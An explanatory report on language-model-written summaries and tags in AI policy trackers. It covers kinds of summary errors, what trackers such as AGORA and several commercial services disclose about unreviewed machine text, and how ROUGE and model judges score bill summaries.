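# Unreviewed AI summaries in policy trackers and their influence on AI governance

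## How language models summarize and tag laws for trackers

A policy tracker is a maintained database of laws, bills, rules or standards, with a description of each entry. The description usually consists of a summary, from one sentence to a few paragraphs long, and a set of tags, which are subject labels chosen from a fixed list. Someone who wants to know which American states restrict chatbots for children can filter a table in a minute instead of spending weeks reading the bills. Many trackers now use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write these descriptions. Some publish unreviewed machine output, meaning text that no person has yet checked against the source.

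Trackers vary in scope and format. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) covers a single topic and is updated every Thursday. The law firm Steptoe (2026) publishes a table listing each bill, its status and its relevant provisions. AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is closer to a research dataset. Congress.gov, the official site for federal legislation, tracks bills on every subject. A small team at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, produces the site's summaries and subject labels. The team's head called its product "the TL;DR version of legislation" in an interview with the Library of Congress (2024).

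Many tracker readers make policy or inform people who do. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026), a memo by the legislature's own researchers, takes its counts of bills on AI and health (15 in 2023, 168 in 2025) from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves all the state legislatures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a statistical yearbook, takes its count of AI laws in the G20 countries from a tracker named Digital Policy Alert. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, relies on a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum for the claim that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Companies also pay for tracking. MultiState, which publishes *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, follows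 bills for hundreds of clients. FiscalNote sells an AI-driven tracker to government agencies and claims customers in all three branches of the federal government, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Downstream use means relying on a tracker's summaries or tags instead of the legal text in a study, article, brief or decision. Through such use, a mistake in one entry could reach people who never opened the tracker.

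### More bills than people to read them

State legislatures considered over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Chelsea Canada of NCSL, as cited by the Cato Institute. MultiState counted 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites NCSL figures of over 800 bills in the 2026 sessions by March 20. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reported a later tally of more than 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Far fewer bills become law. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025.

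These totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. For laws enacted in 2025, Brennen's center at New York University counts 159, Stanford HAI 150, MultiState 145 and Canada about 100. Stanford HAI includes a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". MultiState also includes laws on self-driving cars and facial recognition, yet its total is lower, so the counts must differ in more than scope. The definition makes a larger difference in Colorado, where CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills since 2021, including 38 that are primarily about AI.

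The pressure to automate summaries is easiest to see in Congress. According to Legis1, members have introduced more than 15,000 bills in the current Congress, and the Congressional Research Service has a significant backlog of summaries. Roughly 12 analysts write them, according to a Citizen Portal account of a June 2026 hearing. That account is machine-written and carries a warning about errors. It also gives 17,000 bills as typical for a two-year cycle, which would require each analyst to finish nearly three summaries every working day. An AI policy tracker with a handful of staff has a smaller version of this problem, and a language model can draft a summary in seconds.

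### From bill to entry

A tracker first has to collect the bills. GPO, the federal government's publishing office, posts new bills by 6 a.m. and offers texts and summaries as bulk downloads, so a simple script can gather federal bills without a language model. State bills take more work; Stanford HAI ran searches on all 50 legislative websites. A single bill can exist in several versions, such as the text as introduced, as reported by a committee, as passed by one chamber and as enrolled (the text that both chambers have passed). A tracker that stores one version without noting which it is will eventually describe the wrong one.

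The next step is screening, which determines whether a document is about AI. A keyword search is consistent but crude, since a law on "automated decision systems" may never use the words "artificial intelligence". A language model can instead read the whole bill and judge whether it is relevant. With either method, wrongly rejected bills are hard to find later because they have no entry in the tracker for a reviewer to check.

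The tracker may then split long documents into segments, often section by section, so that a tag applies to a particular provision rather than to a whole document, such as a defense budget. A script or a model can do the splitting. This can separate duties from the definitions they rely on, since the two tend to be in different sections. AGORA's annotators, for instance, tag each segment without regard to its cross-references or defined terms, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*.

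Trackers use language models mostly for drafting. The tracker sends the model the text of the law and written instructions, known as a prompt, which set the length of the summary and may include the list of tags with a definition of each. The model composes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of the law, the instructions and the answer so far. This process doesn't include a clause-by-clause check of the finished summary against the law unless the tracker adds one.

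"Human review" can mean that an annotator reads the whole law and corrects the draft, reads only the draft and looks up whatever seems odd, or checks every twentieth entry. Only reading the whole law is likely to reveal what the draft left out, but that takes nearly as long as writing the summary from scratch, which is the work the tracker adopted the model to avoid.

Trackers can publish an entry before or after this check. Those that wait have fewer entries and older news. A tracker that publishes first can flag the unreviewed text, as AGORA does, but a flag in a database field is not copied when somebody pastes a sentence from that text into a memo.

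A bill's summary needs updating for as long as the bill is active. On THOMAS, the predecessor of Congress.gov, the Library of Congress described a routine in which analysts wrote an abstract of about 250 words when a member introduced a bill, a fuller digest when a committee reported it or a chamber passed it, another after each major action, and a final summary on enactment. Each carried the date and version of the bill it described. A tracker may fall short of this by leaving an old summary up, or by having a model regenerate the summary from the new text while the record keeps the "reviewed" mark that a person gave to the old one.

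CRS now wants to try AI at a different stage of its work. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that fewer than 3% of machine drafts met the service's standards in a trial. CRS director Karen Donfried later told the Committee on House Administration that the service is breaking the work into discrete steps. She thought AI could be very helpful at an early step, working out which bills are headed for the floor so that analysts can write those up first.

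### Four kinds of error in one clause

The following clause is invented.

> Section 4. (a) A large developer shall report a critical safety incident to the Office of Technology within 72 hours of discovering it.
>
> (b) "Large developer" means a person that trains a covered model and had gross revenue above $100 million in the previous calendar year.
>
> (c) Subsection (a) does not apply to a model used only for noncommercial research.

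Suppose also that the bill as introduced gave developers 24 hours to report incidents and set the revenue threshold at $20 million, and that a committee changed both. An accurate summary of the current text fits in one sentence: developers of covered models with revenue above $100 million must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Technology within 72 hours, except for models used only in noncommercial research.

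An omission leaves out something that changes what the law does. A distortion mentions a provision but changes its force, scope, addressee or status. A fabrication adds something that the source does not contain. Here are four faulty summaries of the clause:

| Faulty summary | What is wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of covered models with revenue above $100 million must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. | The research exemption is missing. | Omission |
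| Developers of covered models with revenue above $100 million may report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, except for noncommercial research models. | "Shall" has become "may", so a duty reads as an option. | Distortion of force |
| Developers of covered models with revenue above $20 million must report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, except for noncommercial research models. | This was right for the bill as introduced and has been wrong since the amendment. | Distortion of scope and status |
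| Developers of covered models with revenue above $100 million must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours or pay up to $10,000 a day, except for noncommercial research models. | The clause contains no penalty. | Fabrication |

The fourth kind of error is mis-tagging, in which an entry carries a tag that does not apply or lacks one that does. Suppose the tracker has an "Education and research" tag for laws that regulate AI in those fields. A model might apply it to this law because the word "research" appears, although the clause mentions research only to exempt it. Anyone who later used the tag to count laws that regulate AI in universities would wrongly include this one.

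The harm each summary does depends on who reads it. A large university with a research model would wrongly conclude from the first summary that it has to report incidents, even though every word of that summary is true. A company with revenue of $50 million would conclude from the third that the bill covers it, although the amendment exempts it. In the third case, the model may have read its text correctly, but someone gave it the wrong text, or the right text too early. The invented fine is perhaps the most believable error, since reporting duties often come with fines.

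### Why legal text is hard to compress

Statutes are harder to summarize than news stories. A news story repeats itself and puts the main point at the top, so a summarizer can drop most of it and lose little, but a statute tends to state each thing once and may qualify it forty pages later. In the invented clause, "large developer" looks like an ordinary phrase, but its definition includes a revenue threshold. If subsection (b) were moved to a definitions section at the front of the bill, a model given only Section 4 could not detect the threshold. The clause never defines "covered model" at all. In a real bill, the definition would be in another section or in another statute that the bill cites by number.

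*Understanding Federal Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service guide for congressional staff, says federal bills are difficult to understand for "the average reader and the seasoned practitioner alike" (Killion, 2021). It warns that titles, headings and general statements of purpose can help explain a bill's substantive provisions but generally will not override their plain language. These are often the most readable parts of a bill, and a summarizer that relies on them will report what the sponsors hoped for instead of the operative text, the parts with practical effect.

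Even a careful reading of a law often can't establish its current status, because that information lies outside the document. Colorado enacted a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026 the following year. Brennen reports that the state then significantly narrowed the law in 2026, so an accurate summary from 2024 would mislead a company today. Stanford HAI explains in its policy chapter that Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act lost most of its private-sector obligations before it passed. However, the timeline at the front of the same chapter describes the act as setting "strict rules for high-impact AI" and links to the bill as introduced.

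### The realistic human alternative

That slip is in an edited report from a major university, which shows that careful institutions also get laws slightly wrong. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which produces AGORA, acknowledges that its human annotators exercise judgment and may tag inconsistently. Readers therefore can't learn much from an error rate for machine summaries unless they know what the tracker would have published without them.

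CRS summarizes about 97% of the bills that go to the floor of Congress, typically a day ahead, according to Citizen Portal. For those bills, the alternative to a machine summary is a good one written by a trained analyst. Most bills never reach the floor, and Donfried mainly wants help with those. Without it, their summaries may arrive months late or not at all. Many state legislators have even less support. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative who regularly uses language models to summarize bills, told McQue that legislators there have no offices and no paid staff.

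A blank entry has the advantage of making it clear that something is missing, but readers won't necessarily turn to the legal text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both chambers of Congress have cleared chatbots for official work, and according to the Committee on House Administration, Representative Keith Self's staff have built an AI tool to summarize introduced bills. A reader who finds nothing in the tracker can generate a machine summary that carries no flag and that no reviewer is due to check later.

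Comparisons between AI and human drafting can easily be too generous or too harsh to the humans if they ignore review. "People are fallible," Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue, adding that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. Calo also pointed out that senior staff and then the members vet those first drafts. Unreviewed machine output is therefore comparable to the intern's draft. Somebody has to read a machine draft against the bill before it can fairly be compared with a summary that the whole office has reviewed.

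## What trackers disclose about machine-written entries

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs AGORA, explains its use of language models in more detail than commercial bill trackers do. It describes each column of the dataset, explains what the model drafts, and marks the entries that no person has reviewed. But its documentation gives no error rate for the model's work, and neither do the pages on which four commercial trackers introduce their AI summaries.

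### How AGORA makes an entry

Human screeners choose documents from sources such as Congress.gov and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, keeping whatever "directly and substantively" addresses AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that one person makes each decision, consulting colleagues about hard cases, and that screeners exclude bills that mention AI only in their findings. The screener then records the title, dates and status, saves a plain-text copy where possible, and usually divides it into segments. A very large law, such as the annual defense authorization act, gets a separate entry for each distinct part that deals with AI.

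Next, the Observatory sends the full text to an "off-the-shelf" commercial language model, with prompts its staff wrote. The model drafts summaries of the whole document and of each segment. The output of commercial models varies with the model and the prompt, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, but the Observatory's documentation doesn't name the model or include the prompts. An outsider therefore can't rerun the drafting or tell whether a change of model has made the drafts better or worse.

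An annotator then reads the whole document, revises the drafts and applies tags from a codebook that covers 77. A second annotator, the validator, also reviews the full document. The two discuss any disagreements, and the project's leaders settle those that remain.

Once a screener has accepted a document, an automated script publishes the entry before any of this review. The rule was different in July 2024, when Arnold and colleagues wrote that complete records went into the public dataset. They counted 168 fully annotated documents and 278 that had passed screening but were still being annotated, about 62% of the total. Under that earlier rule, those 278 would have stayed out of the public dataset until people had finished with them, whereas now they would appear at once with machine summaries. The current rule is probably better for someone trying to find a law, as long as they notice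 which summaries are drafts.

Machine drafting speeds up only the summary-writing step of adding a document to a tracker. *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026), a June roundup from the Emerging Technology Observatory, reports a total of over 1,000 documents, 67 of them added in the previous four months. One of the 67 was an Arkansas law enacted in April 2025, which must have waited at least nine months for its entry. The Observatory collects state documents ad hoc, so delays like this one probably come from finding and screening the law, and a faster summary wouldn't have helped much.

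### The flag for unreviewed text

The dataset has one table with a row for each document and another with a row for each segment. Both have a column called "Summaries and tags include unreviewed machine output". The value is TRUE when a language model generated some of the row's summary or tag content and no annotator has finished reviewing that row. Two other columns record the stages of human work, and together the three tell a user what kind of text a machine-drafted entry contains:

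| Annotated? | Validated? | Unreviewed machine output? | What the summary is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | A machine draft |
| TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | A text that one annotator has revised |
| TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | A text that a second annotator has also checked |

A user can leave out the machine drafts by downloading the dataset, opening the documents table in a spreadsheet and keeping only the rows where the flag is FALSE. Anyone working with segments has to filter the segments table too, because each segment has its own flag. The flag changes to FALSE when the first annotator finishes, so a more cautious user would keep only the rows where "Validated?" is TRUE.

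A summary flagged FALSE may have begun as a machine draft that a person then reviewed, and no column records whether it did. Researchers therefore can't use the dataset's columns to compare the quality of revised drafts with that of summaries written from scratch.

Filtering also changes the sample. The Observatory has steered its annotators toward high-profile documents, such as adopted policies rather than proposed ones, so the rows left after filtering probably include too many enacted laws and too few obscure bills. This could matter a good deal to someone estimating how much AI legislation deals with, say, health care, though not to someone looking up a single law.

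Leaving the unreviewed rows in causes a different problem for anyone counting tags. Each of the 77 tags has its own column, defined in the documentation as TRUE if the tag applies and FALSE if it doesn't. The documentation lists no third value for a document that nobody has tagged yet. A user who counts across the whole table could therefore mistake untagged documents for ones that don't address the subject.

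Despite the flag's name, people still assigned AGORA's tags, according to its documentation as of March 2026. The model drafted only summaries "at present", though the Observatory said it might also use models for provisional segment tags in the future. Column names can also mislead for reasons unrelated to models. The same documentation defines the column "Primarily applies to the public sector" as TRUE for documents that mainly apply to the private sector or civil society.

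AGORA's tagging may not remain human. Georgetown is bringing in teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, alongside its existing partner Purdue, partly to "improve and expedite document processing", according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* already uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents by risk, sector and other categories, but those labels are separate from AGORA's own tags.

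The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* describes AGORA's summaries and tags as products of "rigorous annotation and validation processes". That is accurate for finished entries, but the announcement doesn't mention that other entries carry unreviewed drafts. A reader who learns about AGORA there would have to find this caveat in the documentation or notice the flag that the Observatory says it displays prominently on the website.

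Neither the page for Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), the bulk release of June 16, nor the documentation gives the share of entries that currently carry the flag. Anyone can calculate it by dividing the number of TRUE rows by the total, since the 37-megabyte download includes the flag columns. The 62% from July 2024 is a poor estimate of the current share because the archive has more than doubled since then and the Observatory has changed what it publishes.

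The flag also doesn't indicate whether a summary describes the current text. AGORA's copies of documents are unofficial and may be out of date, especially for bills that were still under consideration when a screener saved them. The dataset gives each text's retrieval date, which users can compare with the date of the document's most recent activity. If a bill became law after the retrieval date, the summary may describe a superseded version. But this comparison won't reveal a committee amendment, because the activity column has only three values (proposed, enacted and defunct), and an amended bill that is still pending stays "Proposed" with its original date. In the invented incident-reporting bill, the summary could therefore miss the committee's change from 24 hours to 72 without the dates showing a problem.

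### "Generally reliable and useful"

The Observatory says it has found the machine-generated summaries "generally reliable and useful". This judgment deserves some weight because AGORA's annotators read the drafts alongside the laws, which puts the project in a better position than most readers to judge them. But the Observatory doesn't say how many drafts it assessed or what it counted as an error, so "generally" could mean one bad summary in ten or one in a thousand.

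The Observatory intends the summaries mainly to help users "skim and sift", not to serve as an analytic resource. A draft summary that omits a research exemption can serve that purpose well by leading readers to the right law, but it can also mislead a university that treats it as a statement of its duties. Errors are harder to define because the codebook gives annotators considerable discretion over summaries, and two good summaries of the same law may select different provisions. Writing "may" where the law uses "shall" is still an error, however, and counting only mistakes of that kind would be fairly easy.

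The Congressional Research Service's trial had a much worse result, with fewer than 3% of machine drafts good enough. Some of the rest may have described the bill accurately, because a draft can also fail an editorial standard on wording, length or emphasis. The service needs an official description of the bill, while AGORA wants a draft that helps people find documents and that an annotator can fix later. Both assessments could be right, since the standards differ and the models probably do too. Neither gives the share of unreviewed summaries that would mislead someone about what a law requires, which is the figure a policy reader most needs.

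### The human reliability test

AGORA does have a published measurement of how consistently people tag its documents. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of people, each made up of an annotator and a validator. Each pair decided whether each of the 77 tags applied to each document, making 1,617 yes-or-no decisions. Agreement between the pairs, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.83 across all tags and ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual tags. They described the agreement as "variable but generally substantial".

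AC1 is a measure of inter-rater agreement, meaning how often independent raters give the same label, with a correction for chance. Two people who mostly answer "no" will agree often without reading anything, so the raw percentage flatters them. The formula is

AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of decisions on which the raters agreed and e is the share that chance would produce. For a yes-or-no tag, e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

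The paper also reports a second measure, Guilford's g, as 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1. These figures seem to be mislabeled. For two raters giving yes-or-no answers, Guilford's index is 2p − 1, where p is the share of decisions on which they agree. AC1 can never be lower than Guilford's index, but the published AC1 of 0.83 is lower than the published g. The figures fit if 91.4 is the percentage of decisions on which the pairs agreed. Doubling 0.914 and subtracting 1 gives 0.83, and doing the same with 0.714 gives 0.43. The lowest figure, 71.4%, also matches 15 documents out of 21. So the published 0.83 is probably Guilford's index. Gwet's formula for AC1 would give a slightly higher result, about 0.89 if the test documents had as many tags as AGORA's documents had on average.

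Even so, the coefficient overstates how settled the tags are. The average document had 10.2 of the 77 tags, so most of the 1,617 decisions were about tags that plainly didn't apply. Agreement of 91.4% leaves about 139 disagreements. If each pair applied the average number of tags, it applied about 214 in all, and about 70 of those, roughly a third, would be missing from the other pair's list. This is only an estimate, because the paper doesn't report how many tags the test documents received, but it is closer than the coefficient to what a user experiences when filtering by tag. For the least reliable tag, the two pairs disagreed on 6 of the 21 documents.

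The 0.83 figure comes from a test of tags that people applied to whole documents in 2024, whereas AGORA's annotators now usually tag segment by segment. The test didn't cover summaries of any kind, so a memo that cited 0.83 as the accuracy of AGORA's summaries would be wrong. The figure measures agreement between pairs of annotators rather than the accuracy of their tags, since two pairs who misunderstand a definition in the same way will agree perfectly.

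### What commercial trackers tell their customers

Arnold and colleagues complained that earlier AI policy trackers tended to leave out essential details of their methods. The same complaint applies to the AI summaries in commercial bill trackers. BillTrack50, LexisNexis State Net, POLITICO Pro and Quorum all advertise that AI writes their summaries but say much less about who checks them.

BillTrack50 is the most candid of the four about possible errors. Rogers (2024), writing for the company, says that it "extensively tested" the feature and is very pleased with the accuracy, but gives no figure. Rogers adds that the company can't guarantee every summary is accurate and comprehensive, and tells users to keep reading the full text of bills that matter to them. According to BillTrack50, each summary has a "Report AI Issue" link, and anyone who views a bill's page can read the summary without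 an account. The company therefore leaves at least some of the checking to readers. Someone who knows the bill might report an invented fine, but a reader who has seen only the summary has no reason to suspect that an exemption is missing.

The company ran its tool over all bills from sessions active in 2017 or later. The tool works from each bill's title, its text and the state's summary, where there is one. The state's summary may help the model find the main point of a long bill, but it may also describe an earlier version than the current text the model receives. The finished summaries can go into reports, exports, map widgets, pages that clients share, and a data feed for other software. A summary can therefore appear on a website whose visitors have never heard of BillTrack50, and Rogers doesn't say whether the AI label goes with it.

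State Net is more precise about which documents get a machine summary. LexisNexis generates one for every qualifying version of a bill loaded after December 16, 2025, and for proposed and adopted regulations loaded after March 5, 2026. The text must be between 1,500 and 500,000 characters, which covers more than 95% of the bills in the system. Budget bills, resolutions, executive orders, ballot measures and local ordinances don't get machine summaries. If the system can't generate a summary, for instance because the document is too long, it shows State Net's traditional summary instead. The list of exclusions helps customers identify which documents have no machine summary, but the help page it appears on doesn't mention human review or measured accuracy.

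LexisNexis emphasizes the source material instead, stating in *Innovation With Integrity* that every summary comes solely from the official text on the platform. This rules out some mistakes, such as mixing in a news story about a different bill. But a model can still misread the official text, and sometimes that text doesn't contain enough information. For example, a State Net summary may list key changes from prior law, but a bill that amends a statute may reprint only part of it. The model would then have to describe a change without seeing everything the change affects.

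POLITICO Pro's *Leverage AI-generated Bill Summaries for Faster Information Gathering* dates from the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, and promotes the summaries as a way to save time. Summaries of federal and state bills of at least 500 words appear shortly after the text does. They appear in search results as well as on each bill's page, so a customer can dismiss a bill as irrelevant after reading only its summary. POLITICO's description of the feature doesn't state whether anyone there reads the summaries before they are published, although "shortly after" leaves little time for it.

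Quorum's *AI Bill Tracking* (2025) describes "Why It Matters" summaries tailored to each client's issues, risks and opportunities, along with scores for how relevant each bill is. Two clients may read different descriptions of the same bill. This could be more useful than a generic summary, but it makes errors harder to find because outsiders have no single published text to compare with the bill. Clients may also miss bills that receive low relevance scores. A screenshot on the page shows a score of 97%, which is the software's estimate of how well a bill matches the client's interests, not a measure of the summary's accuracy.

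Quorum presents the absence of outside analysts as an advantage, arguing that such analysts "can't scale like AI Bill Tracking can". It also quotes an executive at the public affairs firm Avoq, who says the firm uses the product in its monitoring for advocacy coalitions and clients in many states. Avoq's clients may get an analysis without knowing which parts began as Quorum's machine output.

BillTrack50 and State Net generate a new summary whenever a new version of a bill comes in, while AGORA's documentation describes no such step. Regeneration keeps the summary of an amended bill from going out of date, but a customer who checks a summary against the bill in February will have a new, unchecked one if the legislature amends the bill in March.

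### Labels inside the text

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, puts its label in the text itself. Its monitor tracks AI incidents instead of laws, but also requires describing many documents quickly. The OECD's entry *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* covers error-filled bills that congressional staff and outside groups had drafted with AI. Its summary ends with "[AI generated]", as does a second paragraph explaining why the monitor classified the event as an incident. Anyone who copies either paragraph whole also copies the label, whereas someone who copies only a summary from AGORA leaves behind the value in its flag column.

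Labelling the explanation is useful because it lets readers examine the model's reasoning, which in this entry is weak. The explanation says that the drafting errors have "directly led to harm", and then lists as harms a disrupted legislative process, a risk of lawsuits and potential unintended legal consequences. Only the first had happened. The other two were only possible, and the monitor has a separate category, "hazard", that seems meant for such cases. The disruption may be enough to justify the classification, but the paragraph still presents possible harm as actual harm, and that distortion would matter just as much in a summary of a law. Readers can learn from the label that a machine wrote the paragraph, but not whether a person checked it.

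The six services compare as follows on four basic questions. "Not stated" refers to the pages discussed above.

| Service | Does it label machine text? | Does a person review it? | Is there an accuracy figure? | Can the reader get to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Yes, on the website and in the data | Yes, after publication | No, only "generally reliable and useful" | Yes, a link and usually a full-text copy |
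| BillTrack50 | Yes, as an AI summary | Not stated; readers can report errors | No, only "extensively tested" | Yes, and the company urges customers to read it |
| State Net | Yes, as an AI summary | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, the summary sits at the top of the bill |
| POLITICO Pro | Advertised as AI-generated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Quorum | Advertised as AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
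| OECD incident monitor | Yes, at the end of each paragraph | Not stated | Not stated | It lists news articles about the event |

A vendor listed as "not stated" may still have staff who check summaries, or internal test results that it hasn't put on a product page. But a customer can't use undisclosed checks or results to decide how far to trust a summary.

### Getting from disclosure to an error rate

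Documentation like AGORA's is good evidence of who writes a summary, when a person reads it and what users can filter out. It doesn't show whether the summaries are accurate, and a tracker with a careful disclosure policy may have worse summaries than one that discloses nothing. Checking accuracy requires comparing a sample of summaries with the laws they describe.

The sample needs more than a handful of entries, but it doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious errors. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, or about 30 in an archive of 1,000 machine summaries. Checking 300 drafts without finding a serious error would lower that limit to about 1%.

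AGORA may already have produced much of the material for such a test. The Emerging Technology Observatory updates the bulk dataset every month, so a summary that carries the flag in one release may appear in a later one after an annotator has revised it. Anyone could compare the two versions and sort the changes into restored omissions, corrected distortions, deleted fabrications and mere rewording. The result would be more informative about the drafts than the phrase "generally reliable and useful", though it would probably understate the errors, since annotators may miss some, and it would cover only the documents they chose to review first.

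## Tests of machine summaries against the text of bills and reports

Researchers have been scoring machine summaries of bills since 2019, when two employees of FiscalNote, a policy-tracking company, released a dataset for it. *BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019) pairs 22,218 congressional bills with summaries written by Congressional Research Service analysts. It also includes 1,237 California bills, summarized by the state's Legislative Counsel, to test whether a method developed on congressional bills would also work on a state's. If it did, legislatures that publish no summaries could use it too.

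BillSum leaves out the longest bills, which are probably the hardest to summarize. Kornilova and Eidelman kept only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, about a fifth of those introduced from 1993 to 2018. Most of the bills they removed were shorter or nearly identical to another bill, but they also excluded very long ones, where summarizing is more like combining several documents. State Net's machine summaries cover texts up to 25 times as long as BillSum's limit, so a good BillSum score is weak evidence that a model can summarize a defense authorization act.

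Many bills in the dataset amend existing law without reprinting it. One would change section 4 of the Endangered Species Act to require the consent of each affected state's governor, but a model given only the bill lacks the text needed to determine what the governors would be consenting to.

### Why word overlap misses a dropped exemption

For years the usual score for a machine summary was ROUGE, which counts the words it shares with a human-written one. The simplest version is

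ROUGE-1 = 2m / (c + r)

where c is the number of words in the machine summary, r is the number in the human reference, and m is the number they have in common. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Other versions count shared pairs of words or the longest shared sequence.

Suppose the human reference is the accurate summary of the invented incident-reporting clause: "Developers of covered models with revenue above $100 million must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Technology within 72 hours, except for models used only in noncommercial research." Counting only exact matches, five machine summaries would score as follows:

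| Machine summary | Kind of error | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "A company that takes in over $100 million a year and trains a covered model has three days to notify the Office of Technology of any critical safety incident, unless the model serves only noncommercial research." | None | 45 |
| The reference without the research exemption | Omission | 85 |
| The reference plus "or pay up to $10,000 a day" | Fabrication | 90 |
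| The reference with the old figures, $20 million and 24 hours | Distortion | 93 |
| The reference with "may" instead of "must" | Distortion | 97 |

The only accurate summary gets by far the lowest score because it uses different words. Paraphrase also lowered the scores in BillSum. Kornilova and Eidelman tested only methods that copy sentences from the bill, and the best of them scored 40.8 on ROUGE-1. Even a program that used the human summary to choose its sentences reached only 45.1.

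Tests on other legal documents have the same weakness. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that ROUGE and most other automatic scores don't measure correctness. This mattered less in 2019, since a program that copies whole sentences can hardly turn "shall" into "may", though it can still leave out an exemption. Language models write their own sentences, so they can make every kind of error in the table.

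### Language models as judges

Recent evaluations often use another language model to score the summaries. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Thomson* for BillSum, one of the tests they used to compare a new model from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters with its competitors. On their legal summarization tests as a whole, ten large models, most released in 2026, scored between 82.5 and 90.0 out of 100, and five small models scored between 84.3 and 89.4. One of the small models, Google's Gemma 4, scored about a point higher than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.8.

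This narrow range could mean that any recent model summarizes legal text well. It could also mean that the judge credits obvious points and misses subtle ones, which would give all the models similar scores. Some models may also have been trained on the reference summaries, since BillSum has been public for seven years and its federal reference summaries are on Congress.gov.

The reliability of a judge's score depends on how the judge produces it. The simplest method is to show the judge an answer and ask for a single score. Chen and colleagues found that such scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with those of four experienced legal experts, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.11 for ROUGE-L, the version based on shared sequences, and 0.78 for a more elaborate method that Chen and colleagues developed.

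That method starts from a reference answer, divided into information that a good answer must contain and information that is merely helpful. One prompt has the judge turn the required part into a list of criteria and check how many the new answer meets. This share is the recall, R. A separate prompt has it split the new answer into claims and check how many the reference supports, which gives the precision, P. The two combine into a score that gives recall more weight:

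F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The accurate summary of the invented clause contains about six required points: who must report, the revenue threshold, the duty itself, the recipient, the deadline and the exemption. A summary that omits the exemption has perfect precision but includes only five of the six points, so its F2 is 0.86. The version with "may" gets 0.83, and the accurate paraphrase gets 1. This ranking is much more sensible than ROUGE's, provided the judge makes no mistakes. But the version with the invented fine scores 0.97, because F2 penalizes an addition less than an omission. To catch fabrications, a tracker would need to check precision separately.

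The correlation of 0.78 comes from answers to legal questions, so it may not hold for bill summaries. Results elsewhere in law are mixed. In *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), which tested summaries of Indian consumer disputes, ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, correlated with human ratings at only 0.43 to 0.52. In *BriefMe* (2025), a test on American legal briefs, an author with a relevant background scored the ratings that experts and a model had given to completed legal arguments. The model's ratings received an average score of 4.9, while the experts' received between 3.1 and 4.3. Some of the disagreement between models and experts may therefore come from inconsistent experts. Experts should agree more often on whether a summary mentions an exemption than on whether an argument is persuasive, because the first question is more factual.

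Even a perfectly accurate judge would leave several things unchecked:

- If the reference summary omits an exemption, the judge has no criterion for it, and a machine summary that makes the same omission can get full marks.
- The judge treats every required point as equal, although a missing exemption can matter far more to a reader than a missing recipient.
- A reference that describes the bill as introduced will make an outdated summary look correct.

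One remedy for the first problem is to build the list of facts from the source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for sworn witness testimony. A language model extracts individual facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. Another model marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in a summary, and the lawyer decides which missing facts to add. The prototype used Anthropic models from 2024, and the paper gives no error rates. The method would suit bills, where one item on the list could be "subsection (c) exempts noncommercial research". But if the extracting model overlooks subsection (c), the list will omit the exemption.

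Stricter marking could help when some points matter more than others. Chen and colleagues also used Legal Research Bench, a test by the company Vals AI in which practicing lawyers write the questions and list the items each answer must include, about nine on average. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item, because a partly correct legal answer can read well while missing a critical point. Pass rates are therefore much lower than average scores. If a model got each of nine items right 90% of the time, independently, only 39% of its answers would pass.

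### Expert reviews of bill summaries

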